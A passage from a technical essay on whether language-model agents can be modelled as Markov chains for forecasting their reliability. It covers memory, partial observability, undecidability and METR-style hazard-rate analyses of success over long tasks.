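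Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. With top-p sampling, for example, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total, such as 0.95. All other tokens get zero probability, so the proof that every full window can reach every other no longer works. A finite chain still has at least one stationary distribution, but it may have several, as the toy rule would with its four loops. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) finds a similar effect in a different process, where simple text generators are repeatedly refitted to a body of text that includes their own output. If the generators give unseen sequences zero probability, the process has many stable distributions, each a mixture of repeating cycles.

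Tools cause a more basic problem because their results depend on files that may not appear in the context, so the context window alone lacks the Markov property. Adding the disk's contents to the state restores the property in principle, and the number of states stays finite if the disk has a fixed size. But a one-gigabyte disk has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible contents, and a web search can bring in text from machines that the operator doesn't control.

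Finally, an agent's instructions never leave the window, because a harness like that of Codex includes them in every request. Zekri and colleagues assume instead that the oldest tokens drop out first, so the prompt is gone after K tokens. Even if all the other assumptions held, two agents with the same model but different instructions could settle into different patterns of behaviour, so the model's weights alone do not determine an agent's long-run distribution.

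A supporter of the third view can accept all of this, since adding the missing item to the state fixes each departure. The finite chain still correctly describes a language model running by itself, but its main result, that the chain converges to the same distribution from every prompt, generally does not carry over to an agent.

### Reading as improvement, writing as evaluation

*Memento 2* (Wang, 2025) defines a Stateful Reflective Decision Process, in which the state x = (s, M) combines the environment's state s with the agent's memory M. The memory grows over time and consists of cases, each of which records a past state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

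Every step has two stages. The agent first retrieves a case c from memory with probability μ(c | s, M). The language model, whose weights stay frozen, then chooses an action a with probability p(a | s, c). The chance of taking action a is therefore

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) p(a | s, c)

After the environment responds, the agent writes the new case to its memory, M. The agent's next action depends on M, so the environment's state s no longer has the Markov property by itself, but the pair (s, M) does. Wang treats the language model as part of the environment, so the only decision left is which case to retrieve, and the actions in the resulting MDP are memory entries.

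Wang then compares the use of memory to policy iteration. Writing corresponds to policy evaluation because it records how well past choices turned out. Reading corresponds to policy improvement because the agent can favour cases that led to good results. If Q(x, c) is the estimated value of retrieving case c in state x, the improved retrieval rule is

μ_new(c | x) ∝ μ₀(c | x) exp(Q(x, c) / α)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The starting weights μ₀ are higher for cases from situations similar to the present one, and they also cover an empty case that lets the model act without memory. The number α controls how strongly the agent prefers high-value cases.

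Suppose the repair agent is Stuck and has two equally similar cases in memory. In one it pushed on, with an estimated value of 0.40, and in the other it restarted, with an estimated value of 0.58. If we leave out the empty case, α = 0.1 makes the agent about six times as likely to retrieve the restart case as the other, so it retrieves the restart case 86% of the time. If the model tends to copy the case it reads, the agent now restarts more often than it did without the memory, even though its weights haven't changed.

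The first convergence theorem concerns a fixed memory. It assumes that rewards are bounded, that the discount factor is below 1 and that the rule for how memory changes stays the same while the agent evaluates a policy. Alternating between evaluation and improvement then converges to the best retrieval rule for a modified objective, which subtracts a penalty for deviating from μ₀. The theorem is close to the ordinary one for policy iteration and has a similar limitation, because the agent learns to make the best use of the cases it has, but those cases may be poor.

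A second theorem lets the memory change while the agent learns. In addition to bounded rewards and discounting, it has four conditions:

- The updates to values and to memory both shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sizes add up to infinity. Memory updates must also become vanishingly small compared with value updates.
- Random errors in the updates average out to zero, and their variance is bounded.
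- The values, the retrieval rule and the memory all stay within bounds.
- The memory settles down, which means that its size stays limited and the distribution of its contents stabilises.

Under these conditions, the agent's retrieval rule stays close to the best rule for its current memory, and if the memory converges, the rule converges too.

The last condition assumes that the agent's memory settles down over a long run, which is much of what a forecaster would want to find out. It also fits badly with the theorem's write rule, which adds a new case with probability ρₜ at step t and never deletes any. The first condition requires these probabilities to add up to infinity. If each write is an independent draw, the agent is then certain to write infinitely many cases, and a memory that stores them all will outgrow any limit. Wang suggests a memory of fixed size as one solution. For example,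 the agent could drop its oldest case whenever it adds a new one.

The paper's third main result is that the agent approaches the optimal policy as its memory grows. This requires that for every situation the memory contains a case from an ever more similar situation, and that the agent reliably retrieves such a case. It also requires that the model choose almost optimally whenever it reads a case from a sufficiently similar situation. If Δ is the largest total variation distance between the agent's choices and the optimal ones in any state, the loss in value is at most

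2R Δ / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of Δ is 20,000, so the bound is informative only when Δ is below 0.005.

The assumption about the model's choices is strong because it applies to any case from a similar situation, whether the case records a success or a mistake. A note from exactly the present situation must therefore lead to nearly optimal behaviour even if its advice is wrong. The repair agent violates this assumption, since its misleading note makes it worse at the task the note describes. Wang's theorem shows that memory leads to optimal behaviour if the model uses every relevant memory well, and whether a real agent does so is an open empirical question.

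The second and third results are also hard to combine, because convergence requires a memory of limited size and optimality requires the memory to cover the possible situations ever more densely. Both can hold if there are few enough situations to store a case for each. A coding agent sees a nearly endless variety of files and error messages, so a limited memory would leave some situations uncovered.

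Many agents don't estimate the value of each memory entry. They append notes and later search for similar text, so Wang's theorems do not describe their behaviour even if all the other conditions hold. The definition of the state applies more widely than the theorems, because any agent that reads and writes a memory has a state of the form (s, M), whether or not it learns from that memory.

### The price of a state that never repeats

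If an agent only adds to its memory, M grows with every write. If it also writes at every step, it can never return to an earlier full state, even if it does the same thing each time. A time stamp in a log file has the same effect.

Every full state of an endless run is then transient. A stationary distribution can give positive probability only to recurrent states, so the process has no stationary distribution and no mixing time to compute. Unlimited memory also makes some questions about long-run behaviour impossible for any algorithm to answer in general.

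This does not always matter in practice. Suppose the repair agent keeps a log that it never reads. Its full state never repeats, but the log doesn't affect its actions, so the chain of visible states is as accurate as before. With a stream of new tasks, the agent would still spend a stable share of its time On track. Similarly, one extra state captures the whole effect of the misleading note. A small model may therefore still work when the full state is large, but the argument that any process is Markov in a large enough state doesn't help us find one.

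Designers can also stop the memory from growing without limit. In *AtomMem*, the agent can create, update and delete entries, and its memory starts empty on each new task. As it trained on question-answering tasks, the agent created, updated and deleted entries more often and read them less. Starting from an empty memory gives an analyst many runs with the same initial state, from which to estimate success rates and typical run lengths. Deletion allows a full state to recur within a run, but only if the remaining text and the environment also match exactly.

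Estimation is the more serious problem for a forecaster. To estimate a transition probability by counting, the analyst needs many visits to the same state. If memory only grows, one run can visit a full state at most once, so repeat visits must come from other runs. Suppose each new entry could have ten equally likely wordings. The probability that two runs have the same memory after five entries is then 1 in 100,000. Among 1,000 runs, about five pairs would still match, and after ten entries there would almost certainly be none. From then on, the logs contain only one visit and one next step for each full state, and a frequency of one out of one is compatible with almost any transition probability.

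## The view that memory defeats useful prediction

If each full state appears only once in the logs, a forecaster learns almost nothing by counting transitions. Supporters of the fourth view think this is normal for deployed agents. A language-model agent and anyone watching it observe only part of the agent's world, and the agent writes to files with no fixed size limit. The state that would make the process Markov is therefore partly hidden, and either too large to list or unbounded. On this view, a theory that needs such a state is of little use for forecasting, even if its theorems are true.

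Michael Cohen makes a related argument in the online post *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* Cohen sees the main benefit of a finite-state MDP as letting a planner store the value of each state and reuse it when another plan leads to the same state. Cohen doubts that this matters much for an advanced agent, which would avoid considering most plans even once, and suggests treating the agent's whole interaction history as the state. When a commenter asked whether the objection was to the Markov property, Cohen answered that it was to the assumption of finitely many states.

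Some commenters defended finite MDPs. One argued that theorems are easier to prove for them and that, if an approximate model is good enough, an algorithm could learn which features of a history matter and use those as its states. Another, who had studied why agents with different goals might pursue similar means, said that starting with more complex environments would have taken a lot of time for little benefit.

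These replies defend MDPs as a research tool. Cohen's argument was about planning, but it also applies to forecasting, because an analyst who counts transitions relies on repeated states just as a planner who stores values does. Cohen also remarked that no action in the real world is recoverable, which would mean that the world never returns to an earlier state. A commenter answered that some actions are approximately recoverable. That may be enough for a forecaster, who only needs visible states to repeat approximately.

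### Acting on beliefs

In a POMDP, an agent in state s does not see s but receives an observation o with probability O(o | s). Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, described the general framework. The agent can still keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state in light of everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

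b′(s′) = c · O(o | s′) Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s)

where c is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the repair agent's tests keep failing. Either its patch is wrong or an old cache outside the project folder is interfering, and the error message is the same in both cases. The agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that the cache is to blame. It then runs a diagnostic command that prints a warning 80% of the time if the cache is to blame and 20% of the time if it isn't. After one warning, the probability rises to

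(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

After a second, independent warning it is 0.87.

Suppose the agent has time for one more attempt. Rewriting the patch works 60% of the time if the patch is wrong, and clearing the cache works 90% of the time if the cache is the cause. Neither helps in the other case. If b is the probability that the cache is the cause, rewriting succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − b) and clearing with probability 0.9b, so rewriting is better when b is below 0.4 and clearing is better above that. Plotted against b, the best achievable chance of success falls along one straight line until b reaches 0.4, then rises along another. Smallwood and Sondik showed in 1973 that over a fixed number of steps the best value is always the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief. Each function is linear because a complete plan has a fixed value in each hidden state,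 and its expected value is the average of those values weighted by the belief.

The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the next observation, so beliefs have the Markov property even when observations do not. But even with two hidden states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, because the probability assigned to one of the states can be any number from 0 to 1. Updating a belief correctly also requires the transition and observation probabilities, which nobody has for a real software project.

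An operator can form the same kind of belief about what the logs leave out, such as the 94% chance that a run still On track after 50 steps is following its misleading note. Calculating that figure required the true chances of getting stuck and recovering, with and without the note.

### Two rooms that look the same

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a simple example of what can go wrong when an agent acts only on its current observation. The example can be pictured as two rooms that look identical. In Room 1, action B gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to Room 2, while action A gives a reward of −1 and leaves it in Room 1. In Room 2 the actions are reversed, so A gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to Room 1, while B gives a reward of −1 and leaves it in Room 2.

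With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either room, the expected discounted rewards are:

| How the agent chooses | Value |
|---|---|
| It sees which room it is in | 10 |
| It remembers its last action and alternates | 9 |
| It tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| It always takes the same action | −9 |

An agent that alternates may lose 1 on the first step, but after that it is always right. Without memory, the best it can do is toss a coin. To see why, let p be the probability of choosing A. After one step the agent is in Room 1 with probability p, whichever room it started in. Its expected reward is 1 − 2p in Room 1 and 2p − 1 in Room 2, so from then on it earns an average of

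p(1 − 2p) + (1 − p)(2p − 1) = −(2p − 1)²

per step. This is negative unless p is exactly one half. A fully observed finite MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, but here the best stationary policy has to be random, and a policy with one bit of memory does much better. If the rewards are multiplied by 1,000, so are the gaps between the policies.

Policy improvement also fails. An agent that always takes A soon ends up in Room 1, where it loses 1 at every step and has a value of −10. Taking B once there and then going back to A would have a value of −6.2, a gain of 3.8, so the algorithm switches to B. The new policy soon ends up in Room 2, where it also loses 1 at every step. Now A has a gain of 3.8, so the algorithm switches back. It alternates between the two policies forever without improving.

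In a fully observed MDP, the performance difference lemma rules out such a cycle because the algorithm calculates gains separately for each state. In Room 2, B's gain over the old policy is −0.2, so the algorithm would have kept A there. An agent that can't tell the rooms apart has to make the same choice in both, and changing that choice also changes which room it is usually in. Singh and colleagues use the same double effect to explain why a POMDP may have no stationary policy that is best for every observation at once.

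Memoryless policies aren't always this bad. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that they perform fairly well in many partially observed environments, although finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can always find it.

### Finding the best policy

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how much harder planning becomes when the state is hidden. A computer can find an optimal policy for a fully observed MDP in polynomial time. With partial observation and a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Even with unlimited computation before the run, acting optimally would probably still take too much time or memory during it. One reason is that a plan must specify an action for every possible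 sequence of observations. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences.

Some planning problems with no limit on the horizon are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved this for the problem of deciding whether some plan has a chance of success above a given threshold. They proved similar results for POMDPs with discounted, total and average reward, and for the task of avoiding a bad state. A longer paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the argument to a broad class of problems with an infinite or indefinite horizon in which the agent has only probabilistic information about the state.

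The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic finite automata. These machines have finitely many states and read a string of symbols, moving between states at random in response to each one. If each symbol stands for an action, a string is a plan that the agent carries out without observing anything along the way. Multiplying matrices gives the chance that a given string succeeds. But strings can be arbitrarily long, so checking them one by one would never establish that none is good enough. The problem is undecidable, so no other method always works either. This is true even for one particular automaton with seven states and five symbols, where only the starting distribution varies.

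### Evaluating a policy that already exists

These hardness results are about searching for a policy. A forecaster already has an agent to study, so the task is more like calculating the chance of success for one given string.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes an agent with memory using two rules. Writing z for the contents of the memory, they are

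aₜ = π(oₜ, zₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = μ(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The policy π chooses an action from the current observation and memory, and μ updates the memory. For a language-model agent, μ covers both the management of the context and any external store. If both rules may involve chance, the probability of moving from world state s and memory z to s′ and z′ is

L((s, z), (s′, z′)) = Σₒ Σₐ O(o | s) π(a | o, z) P(s, a, s′) μ(z′ | z, o, a)

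With n world states and m possible memories, the world state and memory together form an ordinary Markov chain with mn states. Its values satisfy mn linear equations, which can be solved without maximizing over actions or tracking beliefs. The equations hold even though the agent can't see the world state s, because they describe what happens to the agent.

The alternating agent in the two rooms needs a chain of only four states, since there are two rooms and the agent remembers one of two last actions. Let x be its value when its next action is the right one, and y when it is the wrong one. After either action, the next one is right, so

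x = 1 + 0.9x

y = −1 + 0.9x

This gives x = 10 and y = 8, and their average is the 9 in the table.

Supporters of the fourth view can reply that m is enormous, about 10³⁰ for a memory of only 100 yes-or-no facts. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* and *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* both treat evaluating a policy separately from finding one, and consider systems with very compact descriptions. A deployed agent is such a system, because a few pages of harness code can define a chain with more states than anyone could list.

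A forecaster can still count successes in complete runs, if the test runs are as long as the runs being predicted. About 400 independent runs estimate the success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the chain has four states or 10³⁰. As Singh and colleagues point out, the definition of a fixed policy's value does not involve the Markov assumption.

Methods that combine one-step estimates are less reliable. Singh and colleagues give an example using temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, this method estimates an observation's value from the next reward and the estimated value of the next observation. In the example, two observations both lead to the same third observation. One of the two always leads to a payoff of 2 a step later and the other does not, but the method gives both the same value. Averaging the payoffs of complete runs would give the right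 values.

### When the notes contain a program

If memory has no limit, prediction can become undecidable. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed how this could happen with an existing language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without any change to its weights. The model's external memory was a table of named entries, one of which contained the next prompt. At each step, a simple program inserted stored values into that prompt, sent it to the model, read instructions from the model's output and updated the memory. The cycle repeated until the next prompt was "halt".

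Schuurmans used this loop to simulate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and a universal one can run any program written on its tape. Schuurmans chose one with 15 internal states and two symbols. Its next move depends only on its internal state and the symbol it is reading, which gives 30 combinations. One state ignores the symbol, so Schuurmans had to check only 29 different prompts. With the temperature set to zero, the language model answered all 29 correctly. If every step is correct, the simulation stays correct however long it runs.

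Suppose a forecaster had a method that could always determine, from the initial contents of the memory, whether this agent would ever reach "halt". The forecaster could then use it to determine whether any program eventually stops. This is the halting problem, and it is undecidable, because if such a method existed, one could write a program that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what the method predicts.

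In this example, the agent is deterministic and all 29 of its responses are recorded, so the forecaster knows everything about a single step. More data on transitions would not help.

The agent is still a Markov chain. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives a general definition of an agent as a set of states, a function that turns each state into a prompt, and a harness that computes the next state from the model's output. Any fixed model then determines the transition probabilities, including the chance of halting at the next step. But the set of states may be infinite, and there may be no algorithm that can always decide whether an infinite chain will ever halt.

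An agent may not even need a separate memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine if it can generate text without limit. The model reads from the front of a growing text and adds to the end, so the unread portion can keep growing. By contrast, the model in Zekri and colleagues' finite chain always reads the most recent tokens and loses everything older.

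None of this shows that a typical agent is hard to predict. Undecidability means that no single method works for every possible content of the memory, but many particular cases are easy. Schuurmans also describes the model's behaviour as brittle. The construction did not work with every language model, and the prompts needed careful design. Even then, Schuurmans could not get the model to reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". If an agent made a mistake on one step in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 20,000 runs would reach 100,000 steps without a mistake. A more careful design could correct mistakes by checking and repeating steps, but a repair agent's notes are unlikely to include such a procedure by accident.

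### Sorting agents by their memory

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, classify agents by the kind of memory their software allows. They look at an agent's traces, which are sequences of observations and actions, and ask which ones are possible:

| Memory kept between steps | Set of possible traces | Computing the chance of reaching a given state |
|---|---|---|
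| Limited to a fixed size | Regular | Possible with a finite Markov chain, by solving linear equations |
| An unlimited stack | Context-free | Needs a model that includes the stack |
| Unlimited, readable and writable anywhere | Recursively enumerable | No general method exists |

A set of traces is regular if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise it. Context-free sets also allow nesting to any depth, as when an agent interrupts a task for a subtask, interrupts that subtask for another, and finishes them in reverse order. A set is recursively enumerable if a program can list all its members, although there may be no way to confirm that a trace not yet listed will never appear.

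Koohestani and colleagues illustrate the three types with an agent that has to book a flight to London for under $500. A simple version fills in a fixed set of fields, such as the date and the budget, and then books. Another keeps a stack of tasks, so it can pause the booking to check a calendar and then return to it. A third can search the web and take notes indefinitely. All three use the same tools. The same software framework can produce agents of different types, depending on its settings. For example, an agent has limited memory if it rereads only a fixed window of its history, but it belongs in the last row of the table if it can store and reread notes without limit.

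A stack makes calculation harder but not hopeless. Suppose an agent finishes each task directly with probability 0.4, and otherwise splits it into two subtasks that it must finish in turn. If subtasks work the same way, the chance x that a task is ever finished satisfies

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The agent's chance of finishing is the smaller solution, 2/3. If the two probabilities were swapped, the agent would be certain to finish. The number of unfinished tasks has no limit, so the chain has infinitely many states, but a single equation is enough because every subtask is a copy of the original problem.

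The classification has weaknesses as a guide to forecasting. Koohestani and colleagues merge detailed states into one abstract state only if the same moves are possible from each of them. This determines which traces can occur, but not how likely they are. For example, the repair agent can make the same moves from On track with or without its misleading note, but the note halves its chance of succeeding at the next step.

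The agent may also have more memory than its designers intended. Koohestani and colleagues warn that their result for limited memory fails if information from outside that memory can affect the agent's decisions. A repair agent with no notes file could still leave comments in the code it edits and read them later. Several agents with limited memory can also become as hard to predict as one with unlimited memory if they share a store with no size limit.

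### Finite disks and step limits

Defenders of prediction can reply that real disks are finite and real runs end. If a deterministic agent and its environment together hold b bits, they have at most 2ᵇ states. Within that many steps, the process must stop or return to an earlier state, after which it loops forever. So one can always decide in principle whether it will stop.

That helps very little in practice. Just 300 bits, less than 40 characters of ordinary text, have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

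A limit on the number of steps is far more useful. Koohestani and colleagues recommend such limits, along with timeouts and caps on storage, to make agents easier to analyse. If the harness stops every run after 500 steps, the operator can estimate the success rate from a few hundred full-length test runs. In the worst case, no general method is much faster than running the agent, but running it for 500 steps is usually practical.

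The reply is weaker if the agent keeps its memory after a run ends. Hu and colleagues distinguish memory within a task from memory that carries over between tasks. If memory carries over, a hundred runs of 500 steps are in effect one run of 50,000 steps, and test runs that began with an empty memory may not represent later runs.

Even a very small memory can make a forecast wrong if it extrapolates from short runs to long ones. Suppose an agent keeps a 14-bit step counter in its notes. For the first 10,000 steps it restarts whenever it is Stuck, and after that it keeps going without restarting. Logs of 500-step runs would look the same as those of an agent that always restarts when Stuck, so nobody could discover the later change from those logs alone. Such a change could also happen without anyone designing it, for instance if a log file slowly filled the disk until the agent could no longer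 save a clean copy.

This is a better argument for the fourth view than undecidability, because it applies to finite agents and to runs of realistic length. But it shows only that such agents are possible. Programmers prove useful facts about many programs despite the halting problem, usually because they can read the code and see what it stores. Similarly, an operator who finds the counter in the agent's notes and knows what it does can predict the change at step 10,000.

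Operators can also choose a type of memory that makes forecasting easier. Koohestani and colleagues advise using the most limited type adequate for the task. Emptying the repair agent's notes and restoring its workspace before every task also keeps test runs representative of later ones, as long as the model, the tools and the mix of tasks stay the same.

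## Whether the risk of failure stays constant during a run

Emptying an agent's notes between tasks makes its runs comparable, but an operator may also want to predict long runs from short ones. This is easy if the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, stays constant throughout a run. Researchers have argued about whether it does since 2025, because the risk seems to fall as a task goes on in some data and rise in others.

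### One working state

The simplest absorbing chain has a single working state, with the same probability h of failure at every step. As in the calculation for rare failures, the chance of completing a task of n steps is

S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ

which decays exponentially with length. With h = 0.01, the agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. The agent has a half-life of 69 steps, the length at which it succeeds half the time. How long it has already run makes no difference, so after 500 clean steps it is exactly as likely to survive the next ten as it was at the start.

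In a chain with several working states, the risk of failure can change during a run. Under "fast, push on", the repair agent can fail only from Stuck, so a run that starts On track cannot fail at its first step. Among runs that are still going, the chance of failing is 0.011 at the second step and 0.022 at the fourth. It levels off near 0.030, when about 15% of the surviving runs are Stuck. If the run starts in Stuck, the chance of failing begins at 0.20 and falls towards the same 0.030.

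The transition probabilities are the same in both cases and never change. A rising or falling hazard therefore rules out the model with one working state, but not the Markov property, and it doesn't show that the agent's policy has changed.

### The half-life proposal

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compares agents' results on tasks with the time people need to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results on 170 tasks, most of them technical: each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time. Its 50% horizon would then be its half-life.

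If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. Across models, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

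People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave a success rate of only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve:

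S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, s is the scale parameter and κ is the shape parameter. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so as t increases, the hazard stays constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. With κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% each time t doubles.

Hamilton's estimates of κ clustered around 0.6 for the models and were about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but κ had hardly changed.

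### What happens at 99% reliability

METR's own curve is log-logistic. If T is the 50% horizon and β is a slope fitted to each model, it has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

Near a success rate of 50% this curve and the Weibull curve are almost the same, but they give very different estimates for the high reliability that much real work requires. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

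| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 2.5 hours | 6.1 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

The fitted curves that Ord compares differ even more. The 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as under the log-logistic curve. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible and concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

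Refits on newer models have not settled whether the risk of failure stays constant during a run. In a March note, METR (2026) compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data, on models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks and predicted the results on that family from the rest. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as most of the other log-logistic versions.

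The note also shows that the estimated shape is sensitive to a few results. Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, and these failures flatten the log-logistic curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about a tenth to more than a fifth, so much of the apparent departure from a constant hazard came from the shortest tasks, where success rates are weak evidence about the tenth hour of a long run.

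Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task under timed conditions, researchers estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. A group of tasks labelled "two hours" therefore includes some that are much shorter or longer, which makes success appear to decline more gradually with length than it does.

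None of this evidence covers the longest runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Studies that follow an agent step by step give a different impression. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

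The chance of getting a single turn right also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but became less accurate as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, because a model's own earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Larger models were more accurate with long histories but just as vulnerable to errors in them.

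These results do not quite show a rising hazard, because the accuracy measure includes turns after a mistake, while the hazard is the chance of failure at the next turn in a run that has not yet failed. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability 0.01 per turn while its history is clean and 0.05 once the history contains any mistake. After 100 turns, 63% of runs contain a mistake, so the average chance of a mistake at the next turn has risen to 0.035, even though the chance in runs without one is still 0.01.

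The distinction matters less if a run can continue after mistakes. A coding agent may notice a wrong edit and continue, but the record of the edit stays in its context. If that record makes later errors more likely, the risk of final failure can rise during the run. A Markov chain can represent this with two working states, one for a history without errors and one for a history with errors, much as one extra state represented the repair agent's misleading note.

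Extended reasoning removed self-conditioning in this task. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. In models without extended reasoning, removing old turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning, but asking the models to check their answers did not fully remove it.

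### Failed attempts in the context

Reasoning models can also do worse when their context contains errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, either alone or with one or two incorrect solutions to the same problem. The prompt told the model to check any solutions it was given before writing a new one. On competition mathematics, adding the incorrect solutions lowered the accuracy of most of the open-weight models by 10 to 20 percentage points.

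The size of the effect varied greatly between models. These are the success rates on a set of hard problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |

On several of the other mathematics sets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing measurable from a single draft.

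Telling the open-weight models explicitly that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, and found that new attempts stayed closer to the wrong draft than attempts made without it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote among independent attempts raised it.

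The experiment measures the effect of a failed attempt on the next one, so it does not give a hazard rate for a long run, but it is relevant to the repair agent's restart action. Restarting from a clean copy of the program restores the files, but the transcript may still contain five failed patches. If those patches make the sixth attempt more likely to repeat the same idea, the chance of recovery after a restart will be lower than with a fresh context. Comparing restarts that keep the transcript with restarts that clear it would show whether this happens with a given agent.

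### Three risks in one run

Few studies measure a true hazard within a run. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured one for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the code and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared earlier in the run, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its context.

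Over 20 runs, the risk of an error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of a run to 0.011 in the second. The risk for copying and adding stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049, although a moderate rise is also consistent with the data. The model never miscounted the records in 8,000 steps.

Part of the rise in duplicate errors came from the experiment's design. Some codes reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, which could only happen late in a run, and the model often missed them. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed it no more often late in the run than early. But the model also raised more false alarms, wrongly reporting a new code as a duplicate once in 3,860 chances during the first half and 39 times in 3,740 during the second. By then the context was longer and contained many more old codes, and the experiment does not separate the effects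 of the two.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The model now lost count in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. In another test, Serval added 10 to one earlier count in the history, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When an outside program repeated the correct count before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

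So the risk of failure per step can vary even for one model on one task. A count that was perfectly reliable for 400 steps failed in every run when the context changed. A long run without failures is therefore good evidence only about runs with similar contexts. Serval's model is small and did not use extended reasoning, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current frontier agents.

### Two studies of longer tasks

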